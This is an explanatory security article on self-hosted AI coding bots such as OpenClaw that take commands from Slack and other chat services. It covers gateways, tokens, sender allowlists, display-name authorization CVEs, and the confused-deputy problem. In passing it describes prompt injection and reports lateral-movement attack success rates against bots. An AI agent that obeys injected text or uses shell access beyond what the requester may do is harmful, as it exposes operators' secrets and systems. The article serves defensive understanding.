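# Security risks of self-hosted AI coding bots connected to team chat

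## How a chat message becomes a command on a company server

A self-hosted AI coding bot is a program that takes requests from a chat service, such as Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams or Telegram, and carries them out by running commands on a machine that its operator controls. The operator is the person or team that installs, configures and is responsible for the bot. Teams use these bots for routine software work. *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026), an article by the security company Snyk, describes engineers whose bots fix tests, catch errors and open pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) while the engineers are away from their desks.

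Self-hosted coding bots are both convenient and risky because they turn chat messages into commands on a server. The possible harm depends on who can insert text along the way and what those commands can affect.

OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, is the best documented of these bots and the source of most of the evidence about them. Some of that evidence applies to other tools because they share the basic design, but some is specific to OpenClaw's settings.

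### The parts of a bot

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact another machine on its own. Software around it turns it into an agent by offering it a set of actions and feeding back the result of each one, so that the next output can build on it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's abilities into planning (splitting a task into steps and revising them), memory (keeping information beyond a single exchange) and tool use. With tool use, bad planning can lead to a deleted directory rather than just a bad answer.

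A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a tool and the parameters to run it with. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the surrounding software intercepts this output and runs the tool. Because a conventional program, not the model, acts on the server, developers can add code to that program that refuses a tool call.

A coding bot's most important tool is the one that gives it shell access, which is the ability to run operating-system commands with the rights of the account the bot runs under. The shell has no separate permissions for running tests and printing a file of passwords, so a bot with shell access can print any password file that its account can read.

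In OpenClaw, a long-running process called the gateway connects the chat services, the language model and the tools. Jin and colleagues point out that the gateway also handles authentication and pairing, the one-time approval of an unknown sender or device, usually by a short code. A sender is anyone whose chat message the bot accepts as a request. Operators configure and command the gateway through a control panel, a web and WebSocket interface that can end up on the public internet.

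The last part, the sandbox, is optional, and OpenClaw does not switch it on automatically. A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container, in which the bot's commands run apart from the host machine. According to Snyk, the operator can either put the whole gateway in a container or give individual tools their own. Containing only the tools can keep the gateway's tokens and keys out of the commands' reach, whereas containing the whole gateway puts the commands in the same container as those secrets.

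### One request, from the channel to the shell and back

A hypothetical company can help show how much damage each weakness would cause. It allows ten engineers to command a bot from a Slack channel with 45 members, five of whom are guests from outside the company. The bot runs on one virtual machine, which stores a GitHub token for 30 code repositories and the password to the staging database, where the company tests changes before customers see them. All ten engineers are in the channel. The other 35 members aren't allowed to command the bot, but they can post messages where it reads them.

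One of the ten writes that the login test fails on staging and asks the bot to find out why.

Slack turns the message into an event, a structured record that includes the sender's user ID, the channel ID and the text. It delivers the event to the gateway.

The gateway first checks whether it should act on the message. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) places this check in a routing layer, which matches the message to a session (the stored record of one conversation) and verifies access and trigger conditions. A typical trigger condition is that the message mentions the bot by name. In the example, the gateway finds the user ID on an allowlist, a list of the only senders it accepts. For direct messages on Slack, the default is pairing, according to OpenClaw's *Slack*. Either way, the check covers only the account that sent the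 message, not the other text the model will read during the job.

The gateway adds the other text next, when it assembles the context. A model has no standing knowledge of the team, the server or yesterday's conversation, so the request must include anything the model should take into account. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation: a base prompt, the text of the installed skills, context files from the bot's workspace, and any overrides for that run. A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that teaches the bot a task. The context also includes the session's earlier messages. The engineer's one sentence may be a small fraction of the whole, and the format doesn't force a model to give it more weight than the rest. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions in text that it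 was only meant to read as material.

The gateway sends the assembled context to the model. Unless the operator runs a model locally, the context, including log excerpts, leaves the company's network and goes to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The model returns either a prose reply or a tool call, in this case a call to run the login test. OpenClaw lets plugins inspect each call before it runs, and once one plugin blocks a call, later plugins cannot unblock it. An operator can also require a person to approve commands. The command runs if no plugin blocks it and any required approval is given.

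The command runs with the rights of the bot's account, and its output goes back into the context for another round. The test fails with a database error. The next tool call reads the configuration file, which contains the staging password, and the one after that connects to the database. One message has now produced three commands, none of which the engineer who sent it chose individually. By default, OpenClaw lets a run continue for up to 48 hours. A separate 30-second limit applies only to how long a calling program waits for the result, so the bot keeps running after that timeout.

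Eventually the model produces text instead of a tool call, and the gateway posts it in the channel, where all 45 members can read it. If the text quotes the configuration line that caused the problem, it reveals the staging password to the five members from outside the company, even though nobody attacked the system.

OpenClaw then saves the exchange in the session's transcript, which supplies part of the context for later requests in the same session. Jin and colleagues consider this persistence itself a risk, because injected text or a stray secret can remain after the request that introduced it. An investigator would also need the transcript, because OpenClaw's separate audit ledger records only where each action came from and how it ended, without the messages, the commands or their output. For example, the ledger could show when the bot ran a tool, but not that the tool printed a password.

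### Socket Mode and webhooks

The trace began with Slack delivering an event. Slack can do this in two ways, depending on which side opens the connection.

With HTTP request URLs, which engineers usually call webhooks, Slack sends each event as a web request to an address that the operator has published. The gateway therefore needs a public address, with a domain name, encryption, and a reverse proxy or tunnel in front. Anyone on the internet can send requests to this address, so Slack signs its requests. According to OpenClaw's *Slack transports*, the gateway verifies each signature with a signing secret that Slack issues to the app. Without this check, an attacker could forge an event with the user ID of one of the ten engineers, and the allowlist would accept it.

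In Socket Mode, the gateway contacts Slack instead of waiting for Slack to contact it. The gateway presents a token and receives a temporary address for a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. It connects to that address, and Slack sends events over the connection. Slack's *Using Socket Mode* notes that the connection needs renewing every few hours and that the app does not have to verify individual events, because the connection itself is already authenticated. Because the gateway opens the connection, its machine can sit behind a firewall that rejects all incoming connections.

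Slack's setup page for the OpenClaw plugin recommends Socket Mode because it requires no public URL. Slack's general guide, *Comparing HTTP & Socket Mode*, recommends Socket Mode for development but HTTP for deployed apps, because long-lived connections occasionally drop and are harder to spread over several servers. For a bot with shell access on a single machine, an occasional dropped connection matters less than having a public address to defend, so the hypothetical team uses Socket Mode, which is also OpenClaw's default.

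Socket Mode removes the need for a public address to receive Slack's events. It does not affect whether the control panel is reachable from outside, and it does not filter content. Slack delivers the same events it would have sent over HTTP, with some extra metadata.

Running more than one copy of the gateway can also let messages bypass the allowlist. Slack allows an app up to ten simultaneous connections and may send each event to any of them. Suppose one of the ten engineers tests a second gateway on a laptop, connecting it to the same Slack app without setting up the allowlist. A guest's message that the virtual machine would have refused may now go to the laptop and run there. OpenClaw warns that gateways sharing an app need equivalent routing and authorization settings, and otherwise recommends a separate Slack app for each, a single relay, or HTTP behind a load balancer.

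With the relay option, a router holds the only connection to Slack and forwards events to the right gateway, which accepts them as already authorized. This puts the router's token and routing table inside the trust boundary, which contains the people and systems that the operator treats as equally trusted. Anyone who can edit the table can choose which machine a request reaches.

### What the two tokens do

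A bot in Socket Mode needs two Slack tokens, which are easy to confuse because the operator copies both from the same settings pages within a few minutes. The bot uses the app-level token to open the connection over which events arrive. It uses the bot token to act in the workspace, within the scopes, or permissions, granted at installation, such as reading a channel's messages or posting in it. In the example, the engineer's question reaches the virtual machine over the connection opened with the app-level token, and the bot uses the bot token to post the answer in the channel.

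Neither the bot token nor the app-level token gives shell access by itself, but a thief could misuse either one. A thief with the bot token could act in Slack as the bot, within its scopes. A thief with the app-level token could open another connection to Slack. Because Slack distributes events among an app's open connections, the thief would probably receive some of the team's messages, and the real gateway would miss them.

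Both kinds of token can last a long time. According to Slack's *Tokens*, app-level tokens do not expire by default, though an operator can opt in to rotation, which makes new ones expire after 12 hours. Bot tokens belong to the app and not to the person who installed it, so the app stays installed when that person's account closes. Slack presents this as an advantage, and for most apps it is. But in the hypothetical team, the engineer who set up the bot can leave the company and lose all her accounts while the bot keeps working, with a GitHub token for 30 repositories and nobody in particular responsible for it.

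OpenClaw can also run on a user token, which makes it act as a real person. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes a bot token as identifying the app as the sender of a message, and a user token as showing that a user's action triggered it. A user token also gives OpenClaw the same workspace access as the token's owner, including every channel and conversation the owner can see. In a channel of 45 people, readers would be unable to tell the engineer's messages from the software's, which is reason enough to give a shared bot its own identity.

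### OpenClaw's names and owners

OpenClaw appears under earlier names in the security literature. Steinberger published the program as Warelay in November 2025, and by January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and changed the name to OpenClaw three days later. Advisories from those weeks use whichever name was current, but all concern the same code base.

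iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI* repeats Steinberger's figures of 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like. Fortune (2026) reports that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project.

That foundation now exists as a US non-profit with 501(c)(3) status, the standard form for tax-exempt charities. It keeps the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and has hired full-time staff to work alongside the volunteers. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it said Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially on technical matters. OpenAI employs him, donates to the foundation and supports the project's model use. The foundation still describes the project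 as independent, and the licence partly supports that claim, since a dissatisfied group could copy the code and continue without OpenAI.

OpenAI has contributed its Codex Security tool to harden the platform, and the Chinese technology company Tencent has added full-time maintainers and a direct line for sharing vulnerabilities. But the software is self-hosted, so when the maintainers publish a fix, each operator still has to install it on the virtual machine running their bot.

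Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to installation, the browser interface, memory, skills, plugins, security and collaboration, which are most of the things a security test would examine. A result from February 2026 may well still hold, but it describes older software and should be cited with its date.

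### Other tools of the same kind

Several companies have built products on OpenClaw that differ mainly in where they run commands. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five variants, which range from programs on the user's computer to services in a vendor's cloud.

| Tool | Maker | Where commands run | How people reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Open-source project under a foundation | The operator's own machine | Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord and other chat services; web interface |
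| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | The user's own machine | Desktop application |
| QClaw | Tencent | The user's own machine | WeChat |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's cloud, or an OpenClaw installation the user already has | Kimi's website |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | A cloud deployment | Ready-made installation in about ten seconds |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Volcano Engine's cloud | Feishu, a workplace chat service |

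The cloud versions are not fully self-hosted. A harmful command runs on a machine the vendor supplies, and the customer's exposure lies mostly in the accounts and keys they have connected to it. However, all the versions in the table share code, and so do some products outside it. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with a restricted runtime, and Microsoft's Scout uses OpenClaw technology for office work. A flaw in the shared code could affect products whose names don't suggest a connection to OpenClaw.

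Bots that share code can behave differently. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw and KimiClaw on the same language model, Kimi-K2.5, and tried to get each to carry out attacks. In tests of lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), the attacks succeeded 8.33% of the time against OpenClaw and 66.67% against KimiClaw. The researchers attribute the gap to the software around the model, including deeper chaining of tools and looser limits at run time. The percentages fit one success and eight successes in twelve attempts, so the exact ratio is unreliable, though a gap that large is hard to explain by chance alone. KimiClaw's website has its own filter, which rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system's account file. The filter checks what the user types, so it doesn't catch dangerous text in a web page that the bot opens later.

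OpenHands, Goose, OpenCode, Open SWE and Hermes Agent are separate open-source projects that also let a language model write and run code. How much of the OpenClaw evidence applies to each depends on its design and how a team has set it up, especially whether it takes requests from chat and whether it runs commands directly on the host. An agent that an engineer starts from a terminal on her own laptop has no list of chat senders to misconfigure, though a poisoned file in a repository can mislead it just as easily. Connecting the same agent to a channel of 45 people introduces the risk of accepting commands from the wrong sender. An agent that runs each task in a throwaway container exposes less of the host, but a GitHub token that the operator passes into the container still gives access to all 30 repositories.

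## Who runs these bots, and on which machines

Who sets up a bot partly determines how much of the company it can expose. The operator may be one employee with a laptop or a department that runs servers for everyone else, and both may use the same software.

| Operator | Who owns the machine | Who holds the credentials | Who would notice a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee with a personal bot on a work laptop | The company | The employee, whose own sign-ins the bot uses | The employee, or the security team if its tools look for the program |
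| An employee who rents a cheap server | A hosting firm | The employee, who has copied keys and tokens to the server | Usually only the employee |
| A team that shares one bot | The company, often through a cloud account | Whoever can log in to the bot's machine, though one member usually set up the tokens | Channel members, who see replies but not commands |
| A platform team that runs an approved internal service | The company | The platform team, through accounts created for the bot | The platform team and the security team |

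Real setups can mix these typical arrangements. For example, a team's bot may well run on a server that one member rents with her own card.

### Bots that belong to one employee

According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, OpenClaw installs without administrator rights, so an employee can put a bot on a work laptop without asking anyone. The employee may not need to supply an API key either. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that guided setup now starts by scanning the machine for the user's existing AI access, such as a sign-in to Codex or Claude's command-line tool. If the company pays for that account, the employee's personal bot runs on it.

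Because the company owns the laptop, it can check for OpenClaw. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes two ways to do this: listing the OpenClaw packages installed on managed machines, and watching for network lookups of the project's domain, openclaw.ai. The list is better evidence, because an employee who only reads the project's website also triggers a lookup. TechTarget goes further and says OpenClaw produces no distinctive network signature that standard monitoring would flag.

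The company can see less when the employee owns the machine. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026), an article for the security company Token Security, describes an employee who installs the bot on a Mac Mini at home, gives it access to the company's Slack, and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The answer passes from Slack through the employee's computer to WhatsApp, and the company controls only Slack. The company is most likely to notice the bot there, because a Slack administrator can review which apps and tokens have access.

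A rented server leaves the company in much the same position, except that the machine is also on the public internet. Cruz's study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, found that cloud hosting was the most common kind of deployment in its scans. A basic server costs about $5, stays on when the user's laptop is closed, and is recommended by online influencers. The hosting firm owns the hardware but has little reason to know that a customer's server holds a token that gives access to an employer's code.

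The employer's own logs may not help much either. If the bot uses an employee's GitHub token, GitHub attributes the bot's actions to the employee. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the same problem in data from Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools its customers use. Many of the agents in that data use their creator's personal access, so the logs don't show whether the employee or the agent took an action. An agent's access may also stay the same when its creator changes jobs within the company. Nudge studied agents that employees build inside products such as Zapier and Atlassian's, not self-hosted bots, but the problem comes from agents using employees' credentials, which self-hosted bots can do just as easily.

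### Bots that belong to a team

The hypothetical company with the 45-member channel runs its team bot on a virtual machine that appears on the company's cloud bill, so somebody there can find the machine and switch it off. It is harder to notice when the bot needs switching off. If it reads a password file, none of the 45 members will know unless it mentions the file in a reply. The person who runs the gateway can watch the bot's work live, but only if they choose to look.

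According to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers describe version 2.0 as ready for a single operator or a single team but not for multi-tenant products, in which one installation serves customers who must be kept apart. Version 2.0 lets the owner of a shared session decide whether a colleague may read it, suggest changes or take part, but the maintainers call these settings a convenience, not a security boundary.

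That matters most to a platform team, which serves several other teams. If it put payroll and engineering on one gateway, it would be relying on a separation that the maintainers don't promise, so it would do better to run one installation for each. TechTarget advises companies to treat each installation like any other privileged service account, with formal approval, regular reviews and a shutdown procedure. It also recommends dedicated credentials with only the permissions the bot needs. A dedicated account limits the damage and also puts the bot's own name in the logs, which solves the problem that Nudge describes.

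### How many companies have one

The most quoted adoption figure is Token Security's 22%, and people often misquote it. Balilti wrote that 22% of the company's customers had employees actively using Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. Business of Tech (2026) reported this as about 22% of the employees at Token Security's customers. If Token Security had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, the original figure could mean as few as 22 users, one at each of 22 customers, while the misquoted figure would mean 22,000.

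The real figure is also less reliable than its precision suggests. Token Security based it on less than a week of analysis and did not publish how many customers it examined or how it recognised a user. Its customers buy tools for tracking this sort of access, so they may not resemble companies in general. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, covered the finding on 29 January, two days after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked, so some of the employees may only have been trying the program for an afternoon. Token Security's article now carries an October 2026 date, which makes the number look much more recent than it is. The figure also combines every kind of operator, so it does not show how many of the bots served a team.

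Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* gives more direct evidence of bots on work machines. The company makes security software for business computers, and in early 2026 its data showed employees installing "hundreds" of AI agents on these machines, often with a single command. Bitdefender doesn't say how many computers it monitored, so the installation rate is unknown, but the data confirms that the situation in the first row of the table does occur.

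Data from the second half of 2026 covers far more companies but is mostly about things other than self-hosted bots. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that the network-security company Netskope found Claude Code in 75% of organisations and Codex in 58%, up from negligible levels a year earlier. According to IT Brief Australia, these percentages describe a subset of Netskope's customers between June 2025 and July 2026. They count coding agents in general, however people access them. They are still relevant to self-hosted bots because OpenClaw's setup now looks for Codex and Claude sign-ins, and somebody at most of these organisations probably already has one.

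Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (August 2026) found that 47% of workplace AI conversations went through personal accounts, based on data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai acquired. The share of employees who use personal accounts may be different, because a small group of heavy users accounts for a disproportionate share of the conversations. If a bot runs on a personal account, the employer can't inspect or cancel its access to the model. The report's chapter on agents discusses their risks at some length but doesn't give the number in use.

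Nudge Security counted agents and found that, among organisations with at least one, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. These agents are built inside other companies' products, such as Zapier, so the median measures how many automations a typical customer has there rather than how many bots have shell access.

### Why 94% of the bots seem to belong to technology companies

Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* sorts the OpenClaw gateways that its scanner found on the internet by industry. Technology has 70,486 observations, or 94.31%. Telecommunications has 3.94%, government has 19 observations and finance has 10. These figures don't necessarily mean that software companies run nearly all the bots or that banks have stayed away.

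The table can't support that conclusion because of how Bitsight assigns industries. A scan finds an internet address, and Bitsight works out which organisation the address belongs to. For a rented server, that is usually the hosting firm. If a bank employee runs a bot on a rented $5 server, the bot counts under Technology. So would the hypothetical team's virtual machine if its control panel were public, whatever industry the company was in. Bitsight warns in a footnote that this over-represents service providers, and Cruz likewise describes the technology sector as where cloud and hosting firms turn up.

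The industry percentages also leave out roughly a fifth of the observations, which have no industry listed. The percentages imply that about 74,700 observations have an industry, while the same page's breakdown by country implies about 95,800 in total.

The rows with small counts may be more informative than the largest one. An address that belongs to a bank suggests that the bot runs on the bank's own network. Cruz, who also found gateways in healthcare, insurance and government, considers such cases more worrying. But the ten observations in finance include only bots at addresses registered to financial firms, so many more people in finance could be running bots elsewhere.

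### Why internet scans miss team bots

Bitsight's daily probe tried OpenClaw's default port, 18789, on every public address. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, searched for web pages with the control panel's title. Both methods can find only exposed instances, meaning gateways whose control panel responds from the public internet, with or without a password.

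A scan of the entire internet will not find the hypothetical team's bot if it is carefully installed, even if ten engineers use it all day. By default, OpenClaw listens only on loopback, a network address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Censys notes that the project's documentation recommends an encrypted SSH tunnel for anyone who needs to reach the panel from elsewhere. With Socket Mode, the bot can also receive Slack messages without an open port.

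This makes the scans hard to use even as a rough guide. They miss operators who don't expose their instances, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of operators make the mistake. They can also count one person several times. Cruz mentions users who start and stop servers as they experiment, and his cumulative figure would include each server that looked distinct. Two scans can also disagree. Bitsight's general scanner works through hundreds of ports, so it needs much longer for a full sweep than the single-port probe and catches only some of the gateways on a given day.

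Searching for these bots from inside a company works better than searching from outside, but it covers only that company. *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (Ullrich, 2026) pointed administrators to detection scripts from the security firm Knostic as early as 3 February. A script or an endpoint inventory can find the program on machines the company manages, but not on a server an employee rents. Finding the program also doesn't show whether one person or several can give it commands, because a personal bot and a team bot are the same software with different settings.

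Slack can count the bots in its own workspaces better than anyone else, because every bot needs a connection to Slack. But operators choose their apps' names, so an app called "build-helper" could be OpenClaw or a short script that posts the weather. A reliable count of team bots would require both the chat service's records and an inspection of the machine behind each app, and none of the figures above is based on both.

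### Bans and approvals

The Chinese government's restrictions are the clearest institutional response, though their exact terms are not public. *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (Bloomberg Law, 11 March 2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

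The notices were not all the same. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's text, gives the details:

- Several institutions told staff to report existing installations, for security checks and possible removal.
- Some employees, including at state-run banks, could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
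- One source said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.
- Other notices only required approval before use.

China's reported restrictions on OpenClaw applied to the state sector, parts of which could still use the program with permission, so the common summary "China banned OpenClaw" is too broad. Private companies such as Tencent kept releasing their own versions, and local governments in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw.

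Chinese regulators also issued guidance for a wider audience. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says the regulators' alerts require enterprises to restrict the program's access to sensitive data, strengthen access control, audit logs and ban unprotected use in finance and other key industries. Because the ban covers only "unprotected" use, it leaves room for an approved service.

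Companies elsewhere have received conflicting advice. Bitdefender, which sells software that detects OpenClaw, recommends keeping it off company devices and treating any installation found there as a potential security incident. TechTarget argues against an outright ban because employees may adopt these tools whether or not the security team agrees. It recommends that companies decide which teams may run a bot, what data the bot may reach and which services it may connect to.

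Companies can enforce a ban most easily on work laptops, which they can inspect. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* warns that employees who can't install the program at work may still run it on their own devices, which often hold VPN settings and saved logins for the employer's email and internal tools. If a company bans the bot on laptops without offering an alternative, employees may run it on a Mac Mini at home, where the security team can't see it.

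## Who may give the bot orders

A bot that takes requests from a team needs a rule about whose messages can start a job. A message that fails the gateway's checks can't start a job, but the model may still read it later in the channel's history.

### The checks on an incoming message

OpenClaw's *Slack access control* gives the current defaults for Slack:

| Check | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
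| Direct message from one person | Pairing | Allowlist, open, disabled |
| Group direct message | Refused | Accepted, in all or only in listed conversations |
| Channel | Allowlist | Open, disabled |
| Sender in an allowed channel | No user list unless the operator adds one | List of permitted users |
| Mention of the bot | Required | Not required |
| Message from another bot | Accepted under conditions | Refused, or accepted only with a mention |

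Under the pairing policy, the bot sends an unknown person a code instead of an answer and doesn't take their commands until the operator approves the code. The allowlist policy refuses everyone the operator hasn't already listed. The open policy accepts direct messages from anyone, and the disabled policy accepts none. To choose the open policy, an operator must also add a wildcard to the list of senders, so one careless change doesn't open the bot to the whole workspace.

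Pairing works only if the operator knows who is asking. The operator approves each person once, and OpenClaw stores the approval in an allowlist file on the gateway's machine. A contractor approved in March can still give the bot orders in October unless somebody removes the entry.

When a message arrives in a channel, the gateway first checks the channel, and by default it accepts only those the operator has listed by ID. It then checks the sender if the operator has also listed users for that channel. The hypothetical company listed the IDs of its ten engineers. If it had listed only the channel, all 45 members, including the five guests, could have given the bot orders by mentioning it.

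The mention requirement keeps the bot from reacting to every message in a busy channel. It doesn't protect against a hostile member, who can type the bot's name. OpenClaw also treats some messages that don't name the bot as mentions, such as replies to its messages and follow-ups in a thread where it has taken part. If one of the ten engineers writes "just delete the old branch" to a colleague in such a thread, the bot may treat it as a request.

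Other bots can start jobs too. Their messages must pass the same channel and mention checks, and either the operator must have listed the sending bot for that channel or someone on the owner's list must be a member of the channel. A monitoring app that posts crash reports could therefore start a job, and a crash report can contain text that a stranger wrote.

Changes to the lists apply to new messages without a restart, but a request that the gateway has already accepted keeps the policy it started with. Taking an engineer off the list therefore doesn't stop a job she has already begun.

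These defaults don't hold for every chat service. OpenClaw's *Security* names ClickClack as one of a few workspace services where the gateway trusts workspace membership by default. On such a service, anyone with a workspace account can command the bot, so whoever sends workspace invitations also controls access to the shell, probably without knowing it. The same page also lists container images as an exception because they listen on an exposed network address, but this affects the control panel more than the sender checks.

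Operators can use OpenClaw's audit command to find the worst combinations of settings. The command lists open access combined with enabled tools as the top problem, and its automatic fix switches common open channel policies back to allowlists.

### Names and account IDs

An allowlist's security depends on how it identifies people. Slack gives every account a fixed user ID, but users choose their own display names, can change them later, and can often pick a name that a colleague already uses. If an operator lists "Dana Reed" and the gateway compares display names, anyone using that name can give the bot orders.

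OpenClaw's plugins for Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams, the open chat network Matrix and the Vietnamese messaging service Zalo all had a version of this flaw. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains how the flaw worked. The operator could write names in the allowlist, and the plugin looked up the matching account IDs when the gateway started. If another account had taken a listed name before a restart, the gateway could store that account's ID as the trusted one. Even a plugin that correctly compared account IDs on each message would then let in the wrong person.

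OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), a copy of the advisory for Slack in an open vulnerability database, advises operators to put stable user IDs in the allowlist until they can install the fix. The attacker also needs an existing account on the chat service, so one of the five guests in the hypothetical workspace could have attempted this, but an outsider could not.

The maintainers fixed the Slack flaw in release 2026.5.3. VulnCheck's *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* gives the same release for Zalo. Discord followed in 2026.5.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), and Teams in 2026.5.12, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026). The Matrix advisory, which Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces, gives the same cause under the number CVE-2026-53811. (A CVE number is a public identifier for one vulnerability.)

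Some accounts describe these flaws more broadly than the advisories do. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) states that an attacker only needed to learn the name of one trusted user. It omits the conditions, most importantly that the operator had listed names instead of IDs. VPNCentral says the Zalo flaw involves group names, but the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) refers to the display name of a friend or contact.

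The severity scores don't help much in comparing the five. On the usual ten-point scale, the Slack, Discord and Zalo flaws score 8.6 and the Teams flaw scores 2.3, although the descriptions are nearly identical. The Teams score is lower because it reflects assumptions, not made for Slack, that an attack needs particular conditions and does limited damage. If a bot had shell access, an operator who listed names in Teams had little reason to feel safer than one who did so in Slack.

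The project had already changed its Telegram plugin to require numeric sender IDs, because people can change their usernames and others can take the old ones. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23546* (2026) describes an earlier Matrix flaw that let strangers in if their display name or the first part of their address matched a permitted user's. The plugin didn't check the server name in the rest of the address, so a person with the same username on another server could pass as the permitted one. Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* explains that on Discord, the gateway simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could come out the same.

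VPNCentral attributes the repetition to each plugin processing its allowlist separately, so fixing one plugin did not fix the others. The code-analysis tool agentgg found the five flaws by searching for repeats of bugs the project had already fixed. Any bot that supports many chat services through separate plugins could have the same problem, even if it shares no code with OpenClaw.

According to OpenClaw's current Slack documentation, display names do not prove identity, and operators must turn on a setting whose name starts with "dangerously" to match users directly by name. The gateway still looks up allowlist entries at startup when its token permits, so it is safer to list IDs than names.

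### Messages that went around the check

The sender check can also fail because the gateway doesn't apply it. The latest example in the Slack plugin is CVE-2026-100575, published on 26 September 2026. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), versions before 2026.8.1 did not properly enforce the sender allowlist in group direct messages, so people who weren't on the list could trigger the bot and use tools and data meant for listed users. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7, and the only available fix is to update.

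Two conditions probably reduced the number of teams the flaw affected. Group direct messages are off by default, according to OpenClaw's documentation, and the bot must belong to the conversation. Mentioning it in an existing group message does not add it. But ordinary use could still expose a team. Suppose the hypothetical company had turned group messages on, and one of the ten engineers started a conversation with the bot and two of the guests to sort out a delivery. In an affected version, the guests could then give the bot orders.

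Similar gaps appeared earlier in the year, mostly because Slack delivers many kinds of events besides new messages and each kind needs the same check:

- Slash commands are short typed instructions that begin with "/". Before release 2026.2.14, if the operator had set direct messages to open, anyone who sent one could run privileged slash commands, as VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation in Slack Slash Command Handler via Direct Messages* reports.
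- Buttons and forms in Slack messages could skip the sender check in some shared workspaces. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) explains that an unauthorised member could add text to a session already under way, though this alone did not give the member rights on the host. The fix came in 2026.2.25.
- Edited messages, deleted messages and thread replies that someone also posts to the channel produce events of their own. VulnCheck's *Sender Authorization Bypass in Slack System Event Handlers* reports that releases before 2026.2.26 accepted these from people who weren't on the list.

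The Teams plugin had a simpler fault before version 2026.3.8. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34506*, if the operator listed a permitted channel but left the list of senders empty, the gateway permitted everyone in that channel, though the operator could easily have meant the empty list to permit nobody.

All of these are errors in OpenClaw's code, and updates fix them. Other bots won't necessarily have the same errors, but these show how many places a sender check has to cover. According to the advisories, the project treats one gateway as one trust boundary, so it doesn't promise to protect users of the same gateway from each other even when every check works.

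### The bot's rights and the sender's rights

Even if every check works and a request really comes from one of the ten engineers, the gateway has established only that she may give the bot orders, not which ones.

Let B be the set of actions the bot may take, and S the set of actions the sender may take herself. Safe delegation would allow only the actions that are in both sets:

B ∩ S

A shared bot allows all of B. The difference, B \ S, contains everything the bot may do and the sender may not.

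In the hypothetical company, B includes work on 30 repositories and on the staging database. If a junior engineer among the ten has access to four of those repositories and no database password, B ∩ S is those four repositories. Through the bot, she can also reach the other 26 and the database without attacking anything. If she asks where the company calculates discounts, the bot may search all 30 repositories and quote code from one she has no right to open.

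This is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programs can avoid the problem by checking the permissions of the person behind each request, as a file server does when it checks whether a user may open a file. A shared bot doesn't pass the sender's identity to the systems it uses. The operating system checks the account the bot runs under, and GitHub checks the bot's token, so neither can apply the permissions of the engineer who made the request.

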